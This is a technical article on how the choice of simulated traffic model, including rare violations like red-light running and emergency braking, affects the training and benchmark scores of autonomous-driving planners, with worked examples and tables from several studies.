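Leaving a violation out of the traffic model can change the best policy. Suppose that slowing at a junction carries a penalty of 2 for lost time and comfort, a collision carries a penalty of 100,000, and slowing prevents 80% of collisions. Let p be the chance, per encounter with another driver, of a violation that would cause a collision if the ego vehicle did not slow. The average penalty is then 100,000p for keeping speed and 2 + 20,000p for slowing. These are equal when 80,000p = 2, so slowing is better when p is above 1/40,000. A model without the violation sets p to 0, which makes keeping speed the better choice in training whatever the real value of p.

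| Chance p per encounter | Average cost of keeping speed | Average cost of slowing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Keep speed |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2.2 | Keep speed |
| 1 in 40,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 4 | Slow |

A policy trained in a simulator that sets p to zero learns not to slow. This is the right choice if the real value is 1 in 100,000. If it is 1 in 10,000, the policy loses 6 units per encounter compared with slowing, and has 100 collisions in a million encounters instead of 20. Setting p too high can make the policy slow needlessly, but that loses at most 2 units per encounter, while the loss from setting p too low keeps growing as the real value rises.

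Real rates of red-light running vary widely between types of road user. *Analysis of Traffic Crashes Caused by Motorcyclists Running Red Lights* cites a study in Changsha, China, that found rates of 0.14% for motorists, about 18.6% for motorcyclists and 18.5% for pedestrians. *Common Traffic Violations of Bus Drivers in Urban China* reports that bus drivers in the same city ran red lights in 2.2% of 5,612 observations at junctions in 2013.

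At the motorists' rate, a million encounters would include about 1,400 violations. Most would do no harm, because the other car would cross before or after the ego vehicle. If 1 in 100 violations would cause a collision, there would be 14 collisions, which is below the break-even number of 25. If 1 in 20 would cause one, there would be 70, and slowing would clearly be the better choice. Both shares are assumptions, but they show that the right decision can depend on a few dozen events in a million encounters.

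Such rare events are hard to learn from. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 encounters has a 37% chance of containing no collision-causing violation, and in such a batch slowing looks wasteful. Training needs about 300,000 encounters of each kind for the 6-unit advantage of slowing to reach three standard errors. A fast simulator can supply that many. One of Sisask and colleagues' policies trained on 57 years' worth of driving, which would be about 30 million encounters at one junction encounter a minute. This much experience can make up for violations being rare, but it can't help if the simulated traffic never commits them.

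### Imitation learning

A policy trained on real recordings still faces distribution shift, because its own errors carry it into unfamiliar situations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains how these errors compound. Suppose the policy makes an error with probability ε at each step and never recovers from the first one. In a drive of H steps, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the remaining H − t + 1 steps are then lost. For small ε, the expected number of lost steps is about εH²/2. If ε is 0.001 and there are ten steps a second, doubling the drive from ten seconds to twenty nearly quadruples the expected loss, from about 5 steps to 19.

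Theorists disagree more about when this argument applies than about the argument itself. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that a different training loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability, can avoid the quadratic growth. The result holds only if the policy can represent the expert's behaviour. In their test on a simulated walking robot, error did not increase with task length.

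Continuous actions such as steering can be much harder to imitate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task. These are worst cases, and the paper shows that imitation avoids them if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Recordings of careful drivers are unlikely to cover such a range close to a collision.

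In DAgger, a well-known remedy, the policy drives and an expert gives the right action for the situations it reaches. Foster and colleagues explain that this limits compounding errors when the policy can recover from a single bad action. It may not be able to recover from reacting late to a driver who runs a red light. And if the policy drives in a simulator for safety, the traffic model again determines which situations it reaches. The same is true of reinforcement learning in a simulator, which Jaeger and colleagues describe as free of compounding errors.

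Recordings also contain few violations. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) note in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that the available data often include only typical behaviour. If nuPlan's 1,282 hours of recordings included one junction encounter a minute, they would contain about 77,000 encounters. At the Changsha motorists' rate, about 108 of these would involve a violation. If 1 in 100 violations threatens a collision, the dataset would contain about one such case. Training to reduce the average mismatch gives that case almost no weight.

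Even a perfect copy of the recorded actions may lack the driver's caution. A human may glance left at a green light, see that the crossing cars are stopping and drive on at full speed. The recording shows only a green light and a steady speed. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a related problem in a maze where the expert can always see the goal but the imitator can see only its immediate surroundings. The imitator never learns to explore, because the expert never needed to. The paper addresses differences in what the expert and imitator can see, not in how traffic behaves, but it shows how copying can leave out a precaution the expert had no reason to demonstrate. In the Waymax driving simulator, adding a simple penalty for collisions and for leaving the road reduced the resulting failures.

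### Would learning the physics be enough?

One objection is that collision avoidance is a general skill. A car that runs a red light is subject to the same physics as one that stops, so a policy that tracks distances and closing speeds should be able to avoid both.

Suppose the ego vehicle and another car both approach a junction at 15 m/s, and the ego vehicle has a green light. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 14 m to stop, so the other driver can either stop or continue until the car is 14 m from its stop line. A policy that braked for every car that could physically enter its path would rarely get through a green light. The policy therefore has to act on how likely the other driver is to stop, and in training the traffic model determines that likelihood.

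Once a violation is certain, knowledge of physics helps only if there is still time to act. In a simple example, the ego vehicle and another car, treated as points, are due to reach a crossing point 5 m beyond the other car's stop line at the same moment. When the other car can no longer stop at its line, both are 19 m from the crossing point. If the ego vehicle takes half a second to react, it has 11.5 m left and needs 14 m to stop. If it had already slowed from 15 m/s to 10 m/s and was still due to arrive at the same moment as the other car, it would have 7.7 m left and need only 6.3 m. Training rewards slowing early only if the traffic model contains violations.

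The best evidence for the objection is that GigaFlow, a self-play system that used no human driving data, coped with simulated traffic other than copies of itself. Sisask and colleagues report that it scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, and 99.2% on its own combined measure in Waymax, where the other cars followed the IDM.

But GigaFlow's training traffic was disorderly, because each simulated driver had randomly weighted rewards and some were penalised much less for collisions than others. In the version by Sisask and colleagues, drivers with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions during the last tenth of training. GigaFlow's success is therefore better evidence for varied traffic than for physics alone, especially since Distelzweig and colleagues found that self-play policies trained without such variation collided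 about ten times as often among IDM cars as among copies of themselves.

A small simulated motorway study, *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025), tests the objection more directly. The researchers trained a policy among IDM cars, then trained another car to make it crash. The policy's reward fell, although the physics had not changed. Some of that drop may have come from crashes that no driver could avoid. But a policy retrained among the attackers received more reward and lasted longer against them, so at least some of the original failures were avoidable.

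## What happens when the traffic model is replaced

If a policy depends on the traffic it trained among, replacing only that traffic should change its results. Three studies published between October 2025 and May 2026 do this on a large scale, entirely in simulation. Two use nuPlan, and the third mainly uses PufferDrive, a much faster simulator. All three find that the traffic model affects the scores, but the two nuPlan studies differ on whether learned planners do better or worse without the IDM.

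### How nuPlan scores a drive

nuPlan simulates each scene for 15 seconds and gives it a score between 0 and 1, which papers usually multiply by 100. Karnchanachari and colleagues combine four weighted marks with a set of multipliers:

scene score = multipliers × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

The multipliers cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and making too little progress. Any of them can reduce the score to zero, and the collision and wrong-way multipliers can also halve it.

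The average score alone does not distinguish a planner that crashes more from one that drives closer to other cars. A planner that comes too close to another car once, but otherwise drives perfectly, loses the time-to-collision mark and scores 11/16, or 69 out of 100. If it hits the other car, it can score zero. A four-point fall in the average over 1,090 scenes could therefore mean that 44 scenes went from 100 to zero, or that about 140 lost only the time-to-collision mark.

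### From the IDM to SMART

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with cars controlled by SMART, a model trained on recordings to predict each vehicle's next half-second of movement. Over eight seconds, SMART cars deviated from the recorded vehicles by an average of 0.75 m, compared with 9.6 m for IDM cars. The team tested 13 planners and a replay of the original human driver in both kinds of traffic. They used each planner's released version, so differences in retraining cannot explain the results.

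Three of these planners matter most here. PDM-Closed, the rule-based winner of the 2023 nuPlan challenge, considers 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds, assumes everyone else will keep a constant velocity, and picks the option with the best score. Diffusion Planner learned by imitation and generates a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. CaRL was trained with reinforcement learning inside nuPlan, among IDM cars.

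The team used two large sets of scenes, Val14 and Test14-hard. Val14 has up to 100 scenes of each of 14 types, most of them routine. To build Test14-hard, its creators ran the planner PDM-Closed on 100 candidate scenes of each type and kept the 20 on which it scored lowest, for a total of 280. Distelzweig and colleagues object that this biases the set toward the weaknesses of one planner.

| Planner | How it works | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Test14-hard, IDM | Test14-hard, SMART |
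|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| UrbanDriver | Imitation | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| Replayed human | Recording | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |

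On Val14, 12 of the 13 planners lost between 2 and 8 points, and the IDM planner's score did not change. The learned planners lost the most on time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions. Scores for speed limits and road-keeping, which depend less on other drivers, changed little. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM cars inflate scores by leaving large gaps and yielding early.

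These effects are modest, and the ranking on Val14 hardly changed. CaRL moved just ahead of two planners it had been tied with, and two weak planners near the bottom swapped places. Scores can differ by a similar amount even when the same planner is tested again with the same traffic model. Jaeger and colleagues, who created CaRL, measured its Val14 score at 90.6 among IDM cars, while Hagedorn and colleagues measured 93. The comparison between IDM and SMART is more reliable than one between these two measurements because both runs used identical settings.

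The paper also claims that imitation-learned planners lose most in simple scenes and rule-based planners lose most in hard ones. On average, the imitation-learned planners lost 5.2 points on Val14 and 2.8 on Test14-hard, while the rule-based planners lost 2.0 and 4.5. But there were only two rule-based planners, and one of them, PDM-Closed, lost less on Test14-hard (2 points) than on Val14 (4 points). The rule-based planners' average loss was higher on Test14-hard only because the other, the plain IDM planner, lost 7 points there and none on Val14.

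The planners did better among SMART cars in some scenes, particularly when changing lanes or starting a turn. SMART cars respond to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, and IDM cars do not. When the IDM planner drives among IDM cars, neither responds to the other until they share a lane. Switching the traffic to SMART raised that planner's score by up to 12% in some types of scene. Testing in IDM traffic can therefore understate the difficulty of lane-keeping and overstate that of merging.

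### Lane changes in dense traffic

The largest changes came from interPlan, a benchmark of nuPlan scenes altered by hand, for instance by adding parked vehicles, jaywalkers or denser traffic. Most papers use 80 of its scenes, but *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) uses a set of 335. Hagedorn and colleagues tested 30 lane-change scenes, ten at each of three traffic densities. Each cell below gives the score among IDM cars, then among SMART cars.

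| Planner | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| IDM planner | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| DTPP (imitation plus rules) | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| PlanCNN (imitation) | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |

CaRL's fall from 66 to 29 could come from as few as four scenes, because the average covers ten scenes and each contributes at most 10 points. If four scenes got worse and none improved, the result would be as one-sided as four tosses of a fair coin all landing the same way, which happens one time in eight. Among IDM cars, CaRL also scored far higher at high density than at medium density, which is hard to explain except by the choice of scenes. Still, ten of the 13 planners lost points at high density, and only Diffusion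 Planner and GameFormer gained.

Hagedorn and colleagues take the drop in CaRL's score as a sign that it is sensitive to the traffic it trained in. That may be part of the reason, but DTPP and PlanCNN, which learned from recordings of human drivers, dropped further. CaRL's score also rose at low and medium density, even though the SMART traffic was just as unfamiliar to it there. Retraining CaRL in SMART traffic would test this better, and the team suggests it as a next step.

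The task itself may explain part of the fall. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, dense SMART traffic often leaves no room for a lane change, so the sensible response is to stay in lane. CaRL's score of 66 was barely better than the 62 that PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, scored among dense IDM cars. In one dense scene that the paper illustrates, CaRL suddenly changes lane inside a junction and hits another car.

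*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a somewhat more reliable comparison because it reports all 30 scenes together. However, it shares an author with the SMART study and uses the same kind of traffic, so it is not an independent check. It compares SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed that can change lanes but assumes other cars will keep a constant velocity, with BIBeR, which also estimates how other drivers will respond to the ego vehicle. SPDM scored higher than BIBeR among IDM cars (84.1 to 81.2) but lower among SMART cars (63.4 to 70.0).

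The same work shows that a developer's design choices can also make a planner depend on a traffic model. BIBeR's learned predictor forecast IDM cars poorly because it had learned from people. The team therefore made a second version for IDM and log-replay tests. It first filters out some of the ego vehicle's candidate paths by assuming that all other road users keep a constant velocity. This raised the Test14-hard score among IDM cars from 79.6 to 83.0. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues say the filter partly compensates for unrealistic IDM behaviour, but a developer who saw only the IDM benchmark would have good reason to keep it.

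### Why scores rose in nuPlan-R

A month after the SMART study, *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM with a diffusion model, which generates the movements of other vehicles much as Diffusion Planner generates its own path. Several imitation-learned planners scored higher than they had among IDM cars. On Test14-random, a set of randomly chosen scenes, PlanTF rose from 78.86 to 84.98 and Diffusion Planner from 83.21 to 88.46. PDM-Closed fell from 91.64 to 90.62, as did one learned planner, RasterModel, from 68.64 to 66.28.

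Both teams used Test14-hard, so their scores on it are directly comparable. The last column gives the log-replay scores that Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues list for the same set.

| Planner | IDM → SMART | IDM → diffusion agents | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 → 74 | 75.2 → 67.3 | 65.1 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 → 72 | 76.1 → 67.4 | 66.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 → 63 | 68.8 → 75.7 | 76.0 |
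| PlanTF | 59 → 58 | 60.3 → 73.4 | 69.7 |
| GC-PGP | 43 → 41 | 42.8 → 46.1 | 43.2 |
| Replayed human | 69 → 64 | 68.8 → 85.9 | not listed |

The choice of traffic model affects which planner a developer would choose. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points among SMART cars but loses to it by 8 points among the diffusion agents.

Scoring is unlikely to explain the difference. The two teams' IDM scores for the planners in the table differ by less than 1.5 points, so the teams were evidently measuring nearly the same thing. Peng and colleagues add two measures, the share of scenes with a score above zero and the share in which every core mark exceeds 0.5, but neither enters the closed-loop score. The formula may still enlarge the difference. If a car at a junction gives way in one simulation but not in the other, the ego vehicle can score close to 100 in one and zero in the other.

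**Agent selection** probably matters much more. nuPlan-R ranks vehicles by distance, relative speed and difference in heading to find those most likely to interact with the ego vehicle. Only these vehicles react to it, and the rest replay their recorded movements. The traffic may therefore still closely resemble the recording, and the scores are consistent with this. For PDM-Closed, PDM-Hybrid, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF, each planner's score among diffusion agents is within four points of its score in log replay, and the gap to its score among IDM cars is at least twice as large.

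Imitation-learned planners would benefit from traffic that resembles the recording. Jaeger and colleagues found that such planners do reasonably well in replayed traffic, which they saw in training, but have difficulty adapting to IDM cars. The gains in nuPlan-R may thus come largely from traffic that is closer to the planners' training data. Neither team tested this explanation, which rests on comparing scores from separate papers. Running nuPlan-R once with every vehicle reacting and once with none would help settle it.

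The replayed human driver also scored higher with the new traffic model, getting 75.86 on Test14-random among IDM cars and 94.25 among nuPlan-R's diffusion agents. Peng and colleagues regard such results as evidence that their benchmark is fairer, and a low score for a person who drove safely in reality is suspicious. But a replayed driver cannot brake or steer in response to anything new, so traffic that departs from the recording can cause a collision that the real driver would have avoided. In pure log replay on Val14, Hagedorn and colleagues give the human 94, almost the same as in nuPlan-R. The replayed driver's score is higher when traffic stays close to the log, which is only one part of being realistic.

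**Agent passivity** may account for some of the remaining difference, although the two papers describe the IDM in almost opposite terms. Hagedorn and colleagues call its cars passive, while Peng and colleagues show one forcing its way through a junction without regard to the ego vehicle. Both descriptions fit a car that responds only to the vehicle ahead in its lane. It follows that vehicle cautiously but does not react to anyone crossing its path. SMART cars entered junctions sooner than IDM cars, which made the ego vehicle's task harder. In the example from nuPlan-R, the diffusion agents gave way to the ego vehicle or steered round it. When Diffusion Planner drove the ego vehicle, 1.45% of runs with diffusion agents involved a collision with it, compared with 2.33% for the IDM and 1.53% for log replay.

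Both kinds of replacement traffic resemble recordings more closely than the IDM does by their creators' measures, yet they rank two leading planners in opposite orders. A developer therefore can't interpret a planner's score knowing only that the traffic was "more realistic than the IDM".

### Eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, a benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, tests each planner in eight kinds of traffic. Four were already used in the nuPlan experiments or in training: IDM cars, SMART cars, log replay and copies of a policy trained by self-play. The other four use a second self-play network that drives aggressively, normally or cautiously, depending on the reward weights it receives. Three of these have a single style each, and the fourth mixes all three. The table gives the percentage of scenes with an at-fault collision in Interactive1k, a set of 1,000 scenes chosen for close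 interaction.

| Traffic | Self-play policy | PDM-Closed | IDM planner | SMART as planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Aggressive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Normal | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Cautious | 5.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 15.3 |
| Mixture | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 11.1 |
| IDM | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 14.3 |
| SMART | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Log replay | 21.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 8.7 |

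In these final results, the self-play policy had eight times as many at-fault collisions among IDM cars as among copies of itself, close to the tenfold gap that Distelzweig and colleagues report during training. The gap did not shrink steadily over 10¹¹ agent steps, or about 317 years of driving at a tenth of a second per step. It was even wider for a second policy, whose reward also covered comfort and staying in lane.

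Some of the increase may be because IDM traffic is harder for every planner. PDM-Closed, which did not train against either kind of traffic, had about twice as many collisions among IDM cars as among the self-play copies, and the IDM planner had slightly more. SMART, used as a planner, had about four times as many, and Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that it is poorly adapted to traffic that yields. The self-play policy's eightfold increase is larger than any of these, so unfamiliar traffic probably explains part of it. But the eightfold ratio overstates the effect of unfamiliarity.

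The aggressiveness of traffic is a poor guide to how difficult it will be for a policy. The self-play policy had more collisions with cautious drivers than with aggressive ones, as did every other planner in the table. Cautious agents can block the road or hesitate when the ego vehicle is relying on a gap to open. The simulator also removes agents when they reach their goals, so faster traffic may clear the road sooner.

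The policy's 21.2% collision rate in log replay suggests that it had come to rely heavily on others making room for it, since PDM-Closed collided in only 3.1% of the same scenes. The rules for assigning fault exclude most cases in which a replayed car hits the ego vehicle from behind, so the artefact described earlier can explain only a little of the difference. The 21.2% is not an estimate of the collision rate on real roads, where many drivers would brake or steer away.

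The self-play policy had never trained among IDM cars, so its collisions cannot come from exploiting the IDM. It had adapted to copies of itself, much as a policy trained only among IDM cars can adapt to how they brake for whatever is in front. A policy can come to depend on any single traffic model it trains with, so replacing the IDM in training with another single model may only change what the policy depends on.

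This applies to policies that learn by interacting with the traffic. The IDM planner follows fixed rules and is not trained. It did not do especially well with IDM traffic, where it had collisions in 1.7% of scenes, compared with 1.5% with SMART traffic. Neither BehaviorBench nor the Val14 comparison with SMART shows that IDM traffic clearly favours an IDM planner, as nuPlan's creators had worried it would.

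The choice of scenes can matter even more than the choice of traffic. On Interactive1k, the self-play policy scored higher overall than PDM-Closed in all eight kinds of traffic, but on Random1k, a random selection from the same recordings, it scored lower in all eight. BehaviorBench gives zero to any drive that does not reach its goal. Among IDM cars in Interactive1k, the self-play policy had more collisions than PDM-Closed but scored higher because it changed lanes and reached the goal in 80.2% of scenes, compared with 24.8% for PDM-Closed.

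### What the replacement traffic leaves out

None of these studies compares its benchmark scores with how the same planners perform on real roads. They compare simulated traffic with recordings, which can show that the simulated cars move plausibly but not that a higher benchmark score predicts fewer crashes.

In both BehaviorBench and nuPlan, pedestrians and cyclists only replay their recorded movements. BehaviorBench also has no traffic lights or stop signs, so no car can run a red light. The full interPlan set includes jaywalkers, but the comparison between the IDM and SMART used only the lane-change scenes.

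BehaviorBench's aggressive traffic comes closest to deliberate misbehaviour. A collision at 10 m/s reduces an aggressive driver's reward by 1.2 and a normal driver's by 4.0. The aggressive driver therefore takes more risks, but it still loses reward by crashing, and nothing in its reward encourages it to brake hard on an empty road. A few agents misbehaved by accident, including one that drove in the wrong lane. Distelzweig and colleagues consider such lapses a useful test of a planner, but they did not control how often the lapses occurred.

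Learned traffic mostly reproduces the ordinary driving in the recordings it was trained on, and Hagedorn and colleagues ran SMART in a way that made it even more ordinary. Every half-second, SMART assigns a probability to each possible movement, and the team always selected the most probable one so that repeated runs would give the same result. Suppose SMART gave an abrupt stop a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step. A 15-second scene with 20 cars has 600 chances for such a stop, so random sampling would produce at least one in about 45% of scenes, while always choosing the most probable movement would produce none. The released software can also sample at random, which the team lists as a further test.

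## Sudden braking and red-light running

When the car ahead stops abruptly or a crossing car runs a red light, the ego vehicle has a second or two to respond. The usual rule-based traffic models produce neither unprovoked stops nor deliberate red-light violations. Models learned from recordings may not produce the violations either, because their developers count them as errors. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), for instance, penalizes a traffic model whenever one of its vehicles runs a red light or stays stopped at a green one. This makes sense when a model runs lights by mistake, but it would also penalize a model that reproduced the human rate of violations.

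### How close is too close

Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car and both travel at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle reacts in 0.5 seconds and can brake at 8 m/s².

If the leader brakes at 3 m/s², it has slowed to 18.5 m/s by the time the ego vehicle reacts, and the gap has shrunk by about 0.4 m. The ego vehicle then brakes at 8 m/s² and matches the leader's speed 0.3 seconds later, after the gap has shrunk by another 0.2 m. A gap of about 0.6 m is therefore enough. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle is 4 m/s faster when it starts to brake and remains so until the leader has stopped. It then needs a gap of 10 m, the distance it covers while reacting.

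| Leader's braking | Smallest gap that avoids a collision |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.6 m |
| 5 m/s² | 1.7 m |
| 7 m/s² | 6.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 10.0 m |
| 9 m/s² | 12.8 m |

The required gap grows slowly at first and then steeply as the leader's braking approaches the ego vehicle's own limit. A policy trained only with leaders that brake at up to 3 m/s² has learned almost nothing about the steep part. If its reward favours keeping up with traffic and penalises only collisions, a gap of 1 m is as safe in training as a gap of 10 m.

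Suppose such a policy settles at a gap of 5 m, and the leader brakes to a stop at 8 m/s². After half a second the gap is 4 m and the ego vehicle starts to brake as hard as it can. One second later it hits the leader at a closing speed of 4 m/s. The error was the distance the policy kept before the leader braked, not its response to the emergency.

Ordinary traffic gives a driving policy few examples of sudden braking to learn from. On the I-24 motorway in Tennessee, 68% of recorded accelerations lie between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², and the extremes reach about 3 m/s² in either direction. In an IDM simulation, about 92% lie in that range. The IDM is therefore too gentle even for everyday driving, but training on recorded everyday traffic instead would still leave out sudden full stops.

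### Recorded driving as the idealised model

In *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Fabian Hart, Ostap Okhrin and Martin Treiber found that car-following policies trained on real driving data could collide in simulated emergencies, such as when the leader braked to a full stop. The leaders in the training data were real drivers rather than cars controlled by a simplified formula, but they had almost always driven normally, so the recordings themselves served as an idealised traffic model.

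Hart (2025), in *Robustness of reinforcement learning based autonomous driving technologies*, found the same weakness in obstacle avoidance. The weakness also appeared in artificial training environments that imitated natural driving, which suggests that the shortage of critical situations matters more than whether the data are real.

The remedy was to train behind a leader whose speed changes at random. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, describe an early version, in which the leader's speed v follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a steady pull towards an average:

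dv = θ(μ − v) dt + σ dW

Here μ is the average speed (7.5 m/s), θ is the strength of the pull towards that average (0.132 per second), dW is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise (3.847 in units of metres and seconds). The simulator keeps the speed between 0 and 16.6 m/s. With these values, a leader travelling at 15 m/s has roughly a 2.6% chance of being at least 8 m/s slower one second later. The team chose the values to reflect real drivers, but these settings make near-emergency stops routine in training.

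The policy reached its best average reward after about 8,900 episodes of 50 seconds each, or about 124 hours of simulated driving. When the team then had a leader brake at 9 m/s² to a standstill, the follower stopped without a collision and never braked harder than about 5 m/s². In 15 further simulations behind leaders recorded in Naples, the policy's lowest time to collision (the time until impact if both cars held their speed) was 1.99 seconds, compared with 2.04 seconds for a follower using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The IDM therefore follows safely, but it is weak as training traffic because it makes an unrealistically calm leader.

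The random leader was one of several changes. Hart and colleagues point out that the accelerations available to earlier learned followers excluded full braking, so no amount of experience could have taught them an emergency stop. According to the 2024 paper, conventional reward designs can also encourage a policy to approach other cars aggressively. A collision by one of the older policies may therefore have had causes besides the data.

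The reward in the 2021 version also includes a target gap of 2 m plus the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds, or 24.5 m at 15 m/s, so the policy did not have to learn a safe distance by crashing. (A developer can also enforce a minimum distance by formula during driving, as the responsibility-sensitive safety rules do.) Finally, the simulated car reached any commanded acceleration instantly, whereas a half-second delay would use up 7.5 m of that gap.

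### The car behind and the car that cuts in

Braking as hard as possible makes the ego vehicle less likely to hit the car in front but more likely to be hit from behind. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) studies three cars in a row. The first makes an emergency stop, the third brakes fully after a delay, and a learned policy chooses how hard the middle one brakes.

For example, all three cars may be travelling at 20 m/s, with 20 m between the first two and 10 m between the last two. The first brakes at 8 m/s². The middle car can respond after 0.5 seconds, while the last responds after one second and can brake at only 7 m/s². If the middle car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops well clear of the first car, but the last car runs into it. If the middle car brakes at 6.25 m/s² instead, it stops 3 m behind the first car, and the last car stops about 3.4 m behind the middle one.

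Training a policy among IDM followers, which keep large gaps and react instantly, would do little to teach it this. Wang and colleagues assume that the cars exchange their positions, speeds and braking limits by radio, which gives their policy the information it needs. In simulation, the policy avoided some collisions that an earlier constant-braking formula did not. Combining the two was more reliable than using the learned policy alone.

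When a collision is unavoidable, the policy acts to limit the harm, which Wang and colleagues measure by the square of the closing speed. Their formula divides the harm between the two cars according to their masses, but the two shares add up to that square. One impact at 8 m/s (64) therefore counts as worse than two at 5 m/s (50 in total).

Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, also trained a policy that accounts for the cars ahead and behind, but it estimates their movements from camera images rather than using radio links. In simulated motorway scenes in which three vehicles slow down, the policy succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 36.77% for a speed guide from the US Federal Highway Administration. The guide is a weak baseline, and a comparison with a modern emergency-braking system would be more informative.

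Another driver can also remove the ego vehicle's gap by cutting in. In simulation, MOBIL prevents the worst cases by rejecting lane changes that would force the car behind to brake harder than about 4 m/s². If the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the other car is 5 m/s slower, the normal IDM settings with a desired speed of 30 m/s allow the lane change only if the gap is at least 32 m. Training in such traffic therefore never includes a slower car cutting in 10 m ahead.

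If that car keeps going at 15 m/s, the ego vehicle has enough room, since it needs only about 4 m to match the lower speed. But people often cut in just before a queue. If the other car brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it has moved across, the ego vehicle needs 21 m. With 10 m, it hits the other car after 1.2 seconds at a closing speed of 9 m/s. By Wang and colleagues' measure, this is about five times as harmful as the 4 m/s collision in the following example. A policy can avoid the collision only by noticing the lane change early and slowing down before it is complete.

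### A red-light runner, second by second

At a junction, the ego vehicle has a green light and is travelling at 12 m/s. It covers 6 m during its 0.5-second reaction time and another 10.3 m while braking at 7 m/s², so it needs about 16.3 m to stop.

A building hides a crossing car until it is 30 m from the point where its path crosses the ego vehicle's. The car is travelling at 15 m/s and will run its red light, so the ego vehicle has two seconds of warning. In the worst case, both would reach the crossing point at the same time, which puts the ego vehicle 24 m from that point when the other car appears.

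The table compares an ego vehicle that responds at once with one that waits until the crossing car can no longer stop at its stop line. That line is 5 m before the crossing point, and the crossing car could brake at up to 8 m/s². All distances are to the crossing point.

| Time | Crossing car | Ego vehicle that responds at once | Ego vehicle that waits for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m, comes into view | 24 m | 24 m |
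| 0.5 s | 22.5 m | 18 m, starts to brake | 18 m |
| 0.73 s | 19 m, can no longer stop at its line | 15.4 m | 15.3 m, begins its half-second reaction |
| 1.23 s | 11.6 m | 11.1 m | 9.3 m, starts to brake |
| 2.0 s | At the crossing point | 7.9 m, at 1.5 m/s | 2.1 m, at 6.6 m/s |
| 2.4 s | 6 m beyond it | Stopped at 7.7 m | At the crossing point, at 3.8 m/s |

The first ego vehicle stops with plenty of room. The second arrives just as the rear of the other car is leaving its path, and either clips the car or narrowly misses it. A vehicle whose policy has learned to rely on the green light alone may not brake at all, and would then reach the crossing point at 12 m/s at the same moment as the other car.

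The first two have the same brakes and reaction time. The second loses its margin because it assumes the crossing car will stop, an assumption it would have learned from orderly simulated traffic.

In *Improve Generalization of Driving Policy at Signalized Intersections with Adversarial Learning*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2022) tried to train a policy to rely less on such assumptions. They simulated traffic in SUMO, and the policy planned using a simple formula that predicted how other road users would move over the next 2.5 seconds. One version of the training treated these predictions as exact. In the other, an adversary (a second network trained to make the policy fail) could shift each predicted position by up to 0.8 m in each direction every tenth of a second and slightly alter speeds and headings.

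The team then tested both policies on left turns across oncoming traffic, with 200 simulated runs per setting. A run counted as a pass if the ego vehicle exited the junction without colliding, leaving the road or violating a signal.

| Behaviour of other vehicles | Passes, with adversary | Passes, without |
|---|---|---|
| Some exceed the speed limit by 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Some exceed it by 20% | 90% | 82% |
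| Some exceed it by 50% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% swing into the wrong lane | 96% | 80% |
| 20% swing into the wrong lane | 94% | 72% |
| 50% swing into the wrong lane | 84% | 34% |

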